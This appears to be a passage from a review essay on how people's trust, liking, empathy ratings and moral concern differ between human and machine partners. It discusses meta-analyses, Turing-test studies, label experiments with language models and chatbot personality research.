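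People's actions showed about as much trust in the machine as in the human, for example when they relied on it under uncertainty. They also disclosed as much about themselves to the machine and performed equally well with it. Social alignment, such as taking a partner's advice or moving in time with them, hardly differed either. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value a capable machine as much as a human for what it can do, but not for its own sake.

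### Is "no significant difference" the same as equality?

A result that is not statistically significant may be as compatible with a large difference as with none. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in how natural people thought the interaction was, but the estimate was −0.37, slightly larger in magnitude than the significant difference in likeability. The estimate came from only five studies, and its confidence interval ran from −1.24 to 0.50, so the true average difference could be very large, zero, or moderately in the machine's favour.

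The evidence that people trust humans and machines equally is much stronger for behavior than for self-reports. The interval for behavior is narrow, so an average difference of more than about 0.16 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. The interval for reported trust is consistent with either no difference or a small disadvantage for machines.

Bayes factors help to separate evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence. They compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

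Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is a difference / probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. By a common convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for a difference and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one. The unrounded factor for trust in action is 0.077, so the data are about 13 times as probable if there is no average difference as if there is one (1 / 0.077 ≈ 13). For reported trust they are only 2.8 times as probable, just short of the threshold of 3. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the evidence for equality as strong for trust in action but ambiguous for reported trust.

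A Bayes factor depends partly on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and it is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. If the researchers allowed for large differences, a result near zero will favour equality even when a very small difference exists. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with other starting assumptions, and their main results held.

An average near zero can also hide differences between types of encounter. People were about equally satisfied with humans and machines overall (g = 0.09), but they were more satisfied with the machine in oppositional encounters, such as competing against the partner (g = 0.49), perhaps because losing to a machine hurts less. In cooperative encounters, the difference was not significant (g = −0.08).

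### How much of the difference comes from the label?

Zhou and colleagues allowed the partners to differ in appearance because a humanlike face or a metal body helps participants believe the label. This allows a comparison between studies in which the partners looked different and studies in which they looked the same.

| Response | Partners looked different | Partners looked the same |
|---|---|---|
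| Likeability | −0.54 | −0.06 |
| Competence | −0.61 | −0.17 |

When appearances matched, neither difference was significant, so much of the machines' disadvantage in these ratings may come from how they look rather than from what people are told. This counts against the expectancy bias, which predicts that Omar will like the adviser less because he has heard that it is software. But the interval for competence ran from −0.43 to 0.09, so a moderate disadvantage remains possible even when appearances match. Lew and Walther also found that the label alone lowered social attractiveness in their shopping chat, where there was no body to compare.

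Other results depended on the setting. The competence disadvantage was larger for physical machines (−0.67) than for virtual ones (−0.23). People liked machines less than humans in service encounters (−0.59) and games (−0.83), but not significantly less in teaching or ordinary conversation. The difference in agency was −1.25 when partners met face to face and a non-significant −0.37 when they communicated through a computer.

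These conditions overlap, since a physical robot usually meets people face to face and looks different from a person. Zhou and colleagues tested them one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters. An experiment could separate the effect of appearance from that of identity by giving a human and a machine the same face on a screen and varying only the label, but it couldn't show what a physical body adds.

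Imagined encounters also exaggerated some differences. Participants who read about a partner and imagined the interaction thought the machine offered much less rapport, empathy and similar qualities (−0.71). In real-time interactions, the difference was 0.08. The pattern was similar for attributed responsibility, with differences of −0.63 in imagined encounters and −0.19 in real ones, although only three studies used real ones. People may rely on a stereotype when they have no behaviour to judge.

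### Customers of machines

In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) asked when robots, chatbots and algorithms can replace employees in dealing with customers. They pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies published up to June 2023. Only about 30% of the studies involved real interactions. If imagined encounters exaggerate differences here too, the results probably make machines look somewhat worse than they would in practice.

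Gelbrich and colleagues report an overall correlation of −.127, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. A negative value again means a worse response to the machine. Customers rated machines as much less humanlike (−.380), less warm (−.227) and slightly less competent (−.135). But the correlations for customers' behaviour, such as choosing an agent or buying from the firm, were between −.038 and −.014, and none was significant.

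Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers have reservations about machines but eventually choose or buy from them as they would from people. This conclusion is a little too confident. They call a machine equivalent to a human if its disadvantage is no larger than −.1, but the standard errors imply an interval of roughly −.12 to .09 for behaviour towards the firm. The best estimate is close to zero, but the interval extends slightly past their limit.

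Their results also test the machine heuristic better, because they show which kinds of task favour machines. As the heuristic predicts, algorithms compared better with humans when customers wanted something useful than when they wanted pleasure. But algorithms did no better when a task required more logical or mathematical ability, although a belief in the accuracy of machines should help most with such tasks.

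Chatbots did best in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment, where Gelbrich and colleagues' model predicts a correlation of .281 in the chatbot's favour. The researchers suggest that customers feel less shame because they think a machine can't judge them. Robots had no such advantage, perhaps because other people may be nearby when a customer talks to one.

*Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) extends the data to November 2025, with similar results. Customers still rated machines as less humanlike, warm and competent. The difference in competence disappeared for tasks that could hurt a customer's self-esteem, such as private tutoring, and shrank when the result might fall short, as with financial advice. When bystanders could see the customer struggle, the difference grew to −.418. People therefore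 seem to consider what could go wrong, not just how much is at stake, and a human witness is a disadvantage if the danger is embarrassment.

### Virtual humans with a person behind them

Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) tested the threshold model in immersive virtual reality, the setting it was developed for, by pooling 20 studies with 911 participants. People felt more social presence with a virtual human if they thought a person controlled it (g = 0.65), and they evaluated it more favourably (g = 0.30). This belief had no detectable effect on how they behaved towards it. Felnhofer and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that the belief affects deliberate responses but not automatic ones.

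This interpretation treats behaviour as automatic and ratings as deliberate, but behaviour can be deliberate too. Zhou and colleagues found one of their largest differences in how much money people gave a partner, a decision that takes thought. The virtual reality studies were also small, averaging about 46 participants, so they could easily have missed modest effects on behaviour.

The size of the difference in social presence is also uncertain. It was more than twice as large in the virtual reality analysis as in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, where the result was sensitive to how they handled missing non-significant effects. But both analyses found a difference in the same direction, which fits poorly with CASA.

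### Explaining what a robot does

The meta-analyses measure how strongly people respond, but people may reach the same response by different reasoning. Edwards and Edwards examined this using the *correspondence bias*, the tendency to take someone's behaviour as a sign of their character or attitudes even when circumstances forced the behaviour. For example, people who hear a student defend a position in a debate may assume the student believes it, even though a teacher assigned the side.

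In an experiment with speeches on medical marijuana by a person and a robot, viewers guessed the speaker's true attitude on a scale from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). The table shows the average guesses when viewers knew that someone else had assigned the speaker's position.

| Speaker | Speech in favour | Speech against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
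| Robot | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Viewers showed the bias towards both speakers, but it was more than twice as strong for the robot. Without the human speaker for comparison, the result would have looked like straightforward support for CASA.

Viewers may also reason differently about people and robots. When they judge a person, they may pay too little attention to the fact that someone else chose the position, whereas with a robot they may see no difference between its program and its attitude. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may act as social psychologists towards humans but as behavioural psychologists towards robots, treating a robot's attitude as only a tendency to behave in a certain way.

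Viewers' impressions give this reading some support. A robot that argued against legalisation made a better impression when its position was assigned (4.71 on a seven-point scale) than when it chose the position (3.91), so viewers had not ignored the assignment. Their impressions of the person showed no such effect. The reading also explains how people can attribute less agency to machines yet be surer of what the machines' attitudes are. Someone who thinks that computers only do what their programs tell them will see the robot as having little agency and no hidden opinion that differs from what it says.

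But this was one experiment, and its two speakers differed in more than their label. It shows that an equal result would not have proved that people use the same kind of reasoning for both speakers, but it doesn't show that they use two different kinds.

### Scoring the four views

The table compares the original predictions with the pooled results, relying mainly on Zhou and colleagues. A dash means the view made no clear prediction.

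| | Trust | Liking | Moral concern | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for machines | Same in action, unclear in ratings | Lower, but about the same when appearance matches | Lower | Same |
| CASA | Mostly right | Right only when appearance matches | Wrong | Right |
| Expectancy bias | Mostly wrong | Right overall, doubtful for the label alone | Right | – |
| Machine heuristic | Not supported on average | – | – | – |
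| Threshold model | Mostly wrong | Right overall, doubtful for the label alone | Right | Right |

CASA predicts trust and task performance well, but these results only weakly support its explanation. Omar may follow advice because it is good and add up his budget correctly because he knows arithmetic, neither of which requires a social script. Moral concern is a more demanding test of whether people treat a machine as a social actor, and CASA fails that test if it predicts that people respond equally to humans and machines.

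The expectancy bias and the threshold model explain the results on moral concern well but have trouble explaining those on trust. People usually decide deliberately whether to rely on a partner or tell them something personal, yet the label made almost no difference to either. A defender of the threshold model could call these responses automatic, but would then need a reason independent of the results for treating generosity differently. A defender of the expectancy bias could say that a good conversation corrects low expectations of a machine's usefulness. That is plausible, since all the machines in these studies performed as well as the humans, but it doesn't explain why the correction doesn't extend to moral concern.

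The average results are a poor test of the machine heuristic because they combine objective tasks with other kinds, and people who hold the belief with people who don't. The airline experiment is still good evidence that the heuristic affects some people in some situations, but the heuristic fails as a general prediction that people trust machines more.

None of the four views predicts the whole pattern, but most of it fits the simpler idea that people may treat machines differently from humans when their response depends on something they think machines lack, such as feelings or a will of their own. When the response depends only on how well the machine does its job, people may treat the two similarly. Only Nadia's adviser can enjoy the £5, for example, but both advisers can be right about energy prices. The exception is that people rated machines as less competent than humans who performed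 equally well, though perhaps mostly because of how the machines looked.

Since this idea comes from the results, it needs a new test. A researcher could tell half of Omar's group that any money they share will go to the person who maintains the software. If people give less to machines because nobody benefits, that half should be nearly as generous as Nadia's group. If they still give much less, the label itself must reduce their concern, even when they know a person will receive the money.

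## Language models: what people are told about their partner

Nadia and Omar received identical messages from an adviser, but only Omar believed the adviser was software. For most of the field's history, researchers could set this up only by writing the messages in advance, because people soon noticed when a program was composing its own replies.

Language models can now write messages that pass for a person's, so participants will believe whichever label the experimenter chooses. An experimenter can collect replies from a model and from people, then label each set as human for some participants and as AI for others. This separates the effect of how the partner writes from the effect of what participants believe the partner is.

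### Can people tell?

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from an online research platform. In a later study, another 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each.

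The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person. At 50%, they are doing no better than tossing a coin.

| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |
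| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

The persona was an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models had only some background information and the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human, and they did much worse, so they needed to be told how to pass as human. With the persona, GPT-4.5 matched people's idea of a human better than most real humans did. People who often used chatbots were no better at spotting the machine than anyone else.

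Tests in other settings gave similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. With only 36 games, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell AI from humans. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in groups of three that often included AI teammates. They identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones.

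A false label can also convince people that a human is an AI. Every player in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) was human, but the experimenters labelled some of them as AI. Of the 2,227 players who answered a question about the labels afterwards, only 9% said they had doubted them.

People still recognise machines more easily in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged the most convincing speech system to be human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers. Longer acquaintance may also help people recognise a machine. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted for a week with two partners, one of them secretly a language model, and trusted the model more. But once they were told that one partner was a model, 20 of 22 participants picked the right one, so the messages must have contained clues that they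 hadn't been looking for. Researchers can therefore most cleanly separate the effect of what people are told about a partner from the effect of how the partner behaves in short text exchanges.

### The same answers under two labels

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how strangers become close. In it, 492 students in Germany did a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same questions and read each other's answers. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got "deep talk" questions, such as one asking them to describe their most treasured memory.

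The partner was never online, but random delays made the exchange seem live. Half the sets of answers came from students who had written them earlier in a laboratory, and half from fictional students that Google's PaLM 2 model had invented. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant feeling closer.

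In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. After deep talk, those who read the model's answers felt closer to their partner (4.48) than those who read a real student's (3.85), a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk, those who read a real student's answers felt closer (4.33 vs. 3.82), but that difference was not significant.

The model's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words. This difference may be due as much to the human writers as to the AI. The writers were told to answer within 90 seconds and thought their partner was sitting in the same room, so they may have held back. The answers also came from only six people and six fictional characters, a small sample for comparing humans with AI in general.

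The second study varied the label and used only deep talk. Its 334 participants included the 164 from the first study who had done deep talk. The published averages imply roughly these closeness scores.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by AI | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Answers written by people | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants read the same partner answers under both labels, so the answers can't explain the difference.

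The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The table seems to show this, since the model's advantage disappears in the right-hand column. But the label's effect on that advantage was not significant (p = .155), so chance could explain the pattern. The safer conclusion is that labelling answers as AI lowered closeness, whether a human or the model had written them.

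Participants also wrote less when they believed the partner was AI, an average of 182 words compared with 198. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people were less motivated to engage with AI and so felt less close to it. People who felt less close may also have had less to say. The experiment included a game with real money that might have shown whether the label affected generosity, but nearly half the participants transferred the maximum, and the researchers left the game out of their analysis.

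The table also shows that comparing only accurately labeled answers can hide the label's effect. People who knew they were reading AI's answers felt nearly as close to their partner as people who knew they were reading a person's (3.7 vs. 3.9), probably because the model's writing made up for most of the label's effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a similar result from an earlier experiment on feeling heard, in which AI and human replies did equally well when both had accurate labels.

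### Who wrote the sympathetic reply?

In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) had AI write every reply. Participants valued identical replies more when they thought a human had written them (Hebrew University, *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*).

In one of these studies, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The experimenters told some of them that an AI was writing a reply and others that another participant was writing it. Everyone then read a reply written by GPT-4. People who believed that a person had written it found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations.

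Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study as a class project with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, with average ratings of 9.15 out of 10 for the human label and 8.46 for the AI label. The confidence interval, roughly 0.2 to 0.7, includes the original result, so the study replicated the effect but doesn't show that it has grown. The AI label made replies seem somewhat less empathic, but they still scored highly.

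Participants also rated three aspects of empathy: understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly lowered ratings of sharing and caring, but its effect on understanding was smaller and not significant. Rubin and colleagues did not find this pattern in the original study but did in their next one.

People don't always choose the source whose replies they rate higher. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* reports that participants chose to receive empathy from a human in about 60% of trials. Yet when they chose AI, they rated its replies as better and said they felt more heard.

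### Machine, tool or companion

Labeling a partner as an AI doesn't tell people what sort of thing it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether describing language models differently changes what people believe about them and how they use them.

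In the first study, 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI watched either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. The machine video explained how language models generate text, the tool video explained which tasks they are good for, and the companion video presented them as social partners with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

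| | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers weren't merely repeating what they had heard. These viewers still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. They had become a little less sure that language models feel nothing, but few can have concluded that the models feel much.

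People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more (4.77) than those who watched the companion video (4.31), so seeming more humanlike did not make the models seem more trustworthy. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

Nine months later, a second study with 604 people tested whether the videos affected behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that people could dive at a sunken city and then that diving there was banned.

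The videos again changed beliefs, but they hardly changed how much people relied on Theta. In all four groups, participants gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time. But the machine video made people more wary of contradictions. Among its viewers, agreement fell from 87% when Theta was consistent to 57% when it contradicted itself, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing a model as a machine may encourage scepticism.

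Relying on a factual answer is not a particularly social response, so the study doesn't show whether people who watched the companion video would thank Theta more often or soften their criticism of it.

### What this means for the theories

The label effects count against CASA if it claims that people respond equally to humans and machines. A defender could reply that the label makes people mindful by reminding them what they are talking to. But if knowing that is enough to prevent a mindless response, CASA hardly applies to chatbots, because most users already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 98% of the people who saw no AI label said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

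The evidence fits a weaker version of CASA better. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, closeness rose by 1.03 points during deep talk with a partner labelled as AI, compared with 1.21 points for one labelled as human, so people did respond socially to what they thought was a machine. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also describes an earlier experiment in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was human or AI. Neither result rules out that the activity itself helps. Writing about a treasured memory might make someone feel closer to almost any reader, and Kleinert and colleagues had no group that answered the questions without a partner.

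The results fit the anthropocentric expectancy bias well, because much of the gap existed before the deep talk began. Participants first rated their closeness after a short exchange of names, ages and other basic facts. Subtracting the later rises from the final averages gives first ratings of about 2.96 for the human label and 2.69 for the AI label. The gap was about 0.27 points at the start and 0.45 at the end. It may not really have grown, but there is no sign that a good conversation closed it. These results count against the view that people's low expectations of machines come only from having met bad ones.

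The boundary view holds that people respond less to machines when the response depends on something they think machines lack. It therefore predicts, more specifically than the expectancy bias does, that the label should matter more for some responses than for others. Zhao's results fit this prediction, since it is easier to believe that software understands a problem than that it cares. The finding that people relied on Theta equally whatever they had heard about its mind also fits, because a fact about diving is equally useful whether or not its source has feelings.

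This evidence is only suggestive, however. Zhao didn't report a direct test of whether the label affected the three aspects of empathy differently, and the Theta study had no human label for comparison. Kleinert and colleagues could have tested the prediction by adding the AI label to small talk. According to the boundary view, the label should do little harm there, because saying where you went on holiday doesn't require feelings.

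### A category or a stereotype?

The label "AI" identifies a partner as non-human, but it may also remind people of bland emails or jobs at risk. The effects of the label might then reflect a stereotype people have learned in the last few years, rather than a response to the partner being a machine.

People do have such stereotypes. Some interrogators in the Turing test judged ELIZA, the 1960s program, to be human because it didn't behave as they expected AI to. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Others took ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human, and Jones and Bergen found this was one of the more reliable clues.

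Suspicion of AI also affects how people judge other humans. Rubin's participants found a reply labelled as human less empathic the more they believed that AI had edited it, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the published version of the paper on choosing empathy. The category of the sender can't explain this, because a person who edits a message with AI is still a person. Participants may have thought that the sender made little effort. Zhao found no significant effect of this kind, but that study had a smaller sample and could easily have missed one.

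An experimenter could test this explanation by telling a third group of participants that a person copied the reply from a book of model letters. If they rate it as low as the group with the AI label does, the low ratings probably reflect a lack of personal attention, which is possible with a human writer too. If they rate it clearly higher, the fact that a machine wrote the reply must matter in some other way.

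The objection matters most for predicting whether the label's effect will last. If the label brings to mind clumsy writing, its effect should fade as models improve. If people instead believe that machines can't feel or care, better writing shouldn't help much. Two findings slightly favour the second explanation. Zhao's newer model did not reduce the effect, and in ratings that Chen and colleagues collected nine months apart, those of AI's cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while those of its emotional capacities barely changed (2.14 and 2.19). People seem to revise their opinion of how well AI thinks more readily than of whether it feels. But the comparison of ratings covers less than a year and two different groups of people.

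People also learn to believe that machines have no feelings, so this stereotype is not entirely separate from the category "machine." Many of Guzman's interviewees drew the line between humans and machines at emotion. For people who do, calling AI a machine partly means saying that it has no feelings.

### First meetings and familiar use

The label experiments also resemble a first meeting with a stranger, because participants learned what their partner was, exchanged a few messages and rated the partner within the hour. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year has known all along that it is AI and may rarely think about it.

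Label experiments may overestimate the effect on such users for another reason. Experimenters assign partners at random, so their results include people who would never seek comfort from a chatbot. Regular users have chosen to talk to one and may mind the label less than the average participant does.

Even brief use of a language model can change some beliefs about what these models can do. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had answered questions with Theta's help rated language models lower on cognitive capacities (5.41) than those who hadn't (5.83). Ratings of emotional capacities did not differ reliably. If the label effect depends mainly on beliefs about whether language models have feelings, a few more sessions of fact-checking would probably not remove it, though months of personal conversation might.

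Neither partner in the week-long chats had an AI label, so the results don't show whether people stop caring about the label once they know. They suggest only that a model can keep its advantage in trust for several days when people take it for a person. To test whether the label keeps mattering, researchers would have to label identical partners as human or AI and follow both groups for weeks. This would mean deceiving people about a relationship that might come to matter to them. It also might not work, because a false label becomes harder to believe as an experiment goes on, and nearly everyone in the week-long study could identify the model once they knew to look for one.

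## Language models: how the chatbot behaves and how long people use it

Most people who open a chatbot already know that it is AI, but conversations differ in how the chatbot behaves and how well the user knows it. A user who treats it socially may be responding out of habit, following a routine learned from earlier machines, or acting on a decision about how to treat it. If the cause is habit, people should respond to a friendly tone even when they see no reason to. If it is a learned routine, the routine should change with experience. If it is a decision, people should be able to explain it.

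### Adding humanlike cues

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of research on text-based agents. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) cites it as finding that humanlike cues have a positive effect overall, though the effect is often small and depends heavily on context.

When the agent is a language model, a small effect from naming it Maya is hard to interpret. Even without a name or a face, a language model writes full sentences and answers follow-up questions. The name may add little because those cues already produce a social response, or because people hardly respond to chatbots socially at all. Telling these explanations apart would take the same three-way comparison as in the restaurant example.

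Brandt and Wang also cite studies in which extra cues did not make a chatbot seem more human, and others in which a humanlike appearance made people disclose less about sensitive matters. The second result counts against the claim that more cues strengthen social responses, unless holding back is itself a social response, since people also hold back in front of each other when they are embarrassed.

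In Brandt and Wang's experiment, 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. The chatbot kept a fixed style for half of them and, for the other half, adjusted its style after each message to match the user's, including the use of small words such as pronouns and articles. People who get on well tend to match each other's style without noticing, so if users were responding to the chatbot mindlessly, as they would to a person, they should have favoured the one that matched them.

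Instead, participants were less satisfied with the chatbot that adapted to them, by 0.35 standard deviations, and rated it as less adaptive, although the transcripts showed that it matched their style better over time. Brandt and Wang think the shifting style made the chatbot seem incoherent. That would still be a fairly social complaint, since people also expect a human partner to sound like the same person throughout a conversation. But the result may reflect this particular way of mimicking people more than mimicry in general.

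### Warmth, competence and empathy

People judge strangers largely by how friendly and how capable they seem. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same qualities shape how people see a chatbot. The researchers told 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, that they would be talking to an AI. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.0.

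For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and, separately, of competence. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant had two interactions with every combination of levels, 18 in total, and rated the chatbot after each pair.

The table shows how much the average rating rose, on a seven-point scale, when a quality went from minimal to medium. A dash means the quality had no significant effect.

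| | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 1.02 | – | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Trust | 0.54 | 1.97 | 0.53 | – |
| Usefulness | 0.67 | 2.56 | 0.75 | – |
| Similarity to the user | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Competence affected every outcome that Kadambi and colleagues measured except human-likeness. People value accuracy in any tool, so the large effects of competence on trust and usefulness aren't evidence of a social response. The effects of warmth are better evidence, because participants trusted the friendlier chatbot more and rated it as more useful, even though a friendly tone doesn't make a fact about cell division more useful.

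Other explanations for the effect of warmth are less social. A chatbot instructed to be warm may also give fuller answers or address the question more closely. Most of the benefit also came from avoiding coldness, since going from medium to maximal warmth made no significant further difference to human-likeness or trust. People may expect ordinary courtesy from a chatbot and rate it lower when it is curt.

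The ratings probably weren't mindless, either. Participants rated nine versions of the same chatbot in one session, which would make the changes in tone easy to notice. But the experiment does show that people still care about a chatbot's manner when they know it is AI.

Each participant in Kadambi and colleagues' study discussed biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. The researchers conclude that the personal topics strengthened the effects, making the chatbot seem more human-like and the connection closer. The detailed results support this only weakly. Topic explained little additional variation, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the experiment had about 14 people for each topic in each half, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The question matters because people can be expected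 to care more about a partner's inner life when discussing relationships than when discussing biology.

### A chatbot with the user's own personality

People tend to like others who resemble them. They choose partners with similar traits, whether they meet in person or through an app, and friends show similar patterns of brain activity. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues tested whether people also like language models that resemble them.

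In each of three experiments, participants had two text conversations with AI personas called Pat and Alex. In the first, with 89 people in the final sample, one persona wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. In the second, with 97 people, one was extraverted and the other introverted. In the third, the researchers gave 100 people a personality test and built two chatbots for each person. One matched the person's scores on five traits and the other reversed them, so the reversed chatbot for a sociable, easily worried person was reserved and calm.

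More anxious participants felt a stronger connection to the anxious persona, and more extraverted ones to the extraverted persona. In the third experiment, people preferred the chatbot that shared their profile. The emotional tone of their messages showed the same pattern as their ratings. Tone doesn't depend on self-report, but it may partly reflect imitation, since people often write more gloomily to someone who sounds gloomy.

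The first two experiments are better evidence of a similarity effect than the third. All their participants met the same two personas, so a nicer persona would have appealed to anxious and calm people alike. In the third, the reversed profile was probably often unpleasant, because most people describe themselves as fairly kind and reliable, and the reverse is a rude and careless chatbot. A fairer comparison would have given each participant a chatbot with another participant's personality.

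The measure of connection averaged six statements, two of which were about whether the AI was similar to or different from the participant. A persona could therefore score higher for seeming similar, even if the participant liked it no better. But the score correlated strongly (.89) with an established measure of connection in conversation, so it probably measured more than perceived similarity.

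Nass, Moon and colleagues reported the same effect in 1995 with dominant and submissive computers, so this Stanford finding seems to hold for language models too. It is unknown whether the effect is as strong as it is between people, because no participant talked to a person. The two effects may also have different causes. Similar people have more to do together and can draw on similar experiences, but a chatbot that writes anxiously hasn't had the experiences that make a person anxious. If people still feel closer to it, its wording alone must be enough to produce the effect.

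Castiello and colleagues told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. Participants who followed these instructions were judging a character they had imagined, which is closer to playing along than to overlooking the machine. The result is therefore less clear evidence of mindlessness, although it is hard to imagine anyone deliberately deciding that an anxious chatbot deserves more affection.

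These experiments don't necessarily conflict with Brandt and Wang's, because people may like a partner who happens to resemble them and still dislike one who keeps changing to resemble them. Pat and Alex each kept the same personality throughout the conversation. In the first two experiments, the researchers limited how much of the conversation the model could see so that its personality wouldn't drift towards the participant's way of writing.

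### Do machines have personalities of their own?

Castiello and colleagues described their chatbots with traits that psychologists use for people. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, asked whether those traits fit how people see chatbots. In three experiments, 395 people described text chatbots on a long questionnaire, and the researchers looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. If extraversion is a real dimension of how people see chatbots, for example, those who call a chatbot sociable should also tend to call it assertive.

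Agreeableness passed this test and conscientiousness partly did, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate trait. Dregger and colleagues suggest that people don't think of chatbots as sociable, because chatbots rarely start a conversation, and don't want them to be assertive, because that would mean having an agenda. The researchers also found traits that standard tests of human personality lack, including service orientation and "artificiality", which covers robotic answers and a monotonous tone. They had not planned for another group of answers, about manipulation, control and intrusiveness, which they called Machiavellianism.

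This seems at odds with the finding that extraverts felt closer to an extraverted chatbot. However, one part of extraversion, a positive and motivating manner, appeared in Dregger's results as part of agreeableness. The extraverts in Castiello's study may have been responding to a cheerful chatbot without thinking of it as outgoing. The settings also differed, because Dregger and colleagues mostly studied chatbots that helped with a task, where there is little occasion to be outgoing.

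If people had learned to judge machines by standards specific to machines, we would expect them to have a separate set of traits for machines. But a questionnaire can only reveal the traits it covers, and the structure differed slightly between experiments. People also applied some familiar standards. They were less satisfied with a chatbot that made aggressive jokes, and they felt less social presence when using it.

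In the third experiment, Dregger and colleagues varied how machinelike the chatbot seemed. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their experience of using the chatbot. If falling short of a human partner disrupts communication, the most robotic version should have given people a worse experience. The experiment had only about 34 people in each group and an unreliable measure of trust, so a moderate effect is still possible.

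Dregger and colleagues write that CASA's core assumption remains valid, and cite a 2026 paper by Xue and colleagues, *CASA in Action*. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, that paper applies CASA to smart home fitness, using text mining and surveys to relate features of an AI coach, such as humanness and interactivity, to users' trust and engagement. The paper uses CASA as a framework rather than testing it. A survey may find that people who see their coach as more humanlike also trust it more, but this could be because people who already like the coach rate everything about it highly. Such a finding also can't show that people trust the coach mindlessly, or as much as they would trust a human trainer. The citation therefore adds little to the case for CASA.

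### Please and thank you in chat logs

Besides asking people to rate a chatbot, researchers can use chat logs to see how people address it outside a study. *How To Do Things With Prompts* compares 1,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users shared publicly in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The table gives the share of requests with each feature.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness markers, such as "please" | 16.2% | 10.9% |
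| A task phrased as a question ("Can you translate this?") | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| A fragment ("to English") | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted text with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |

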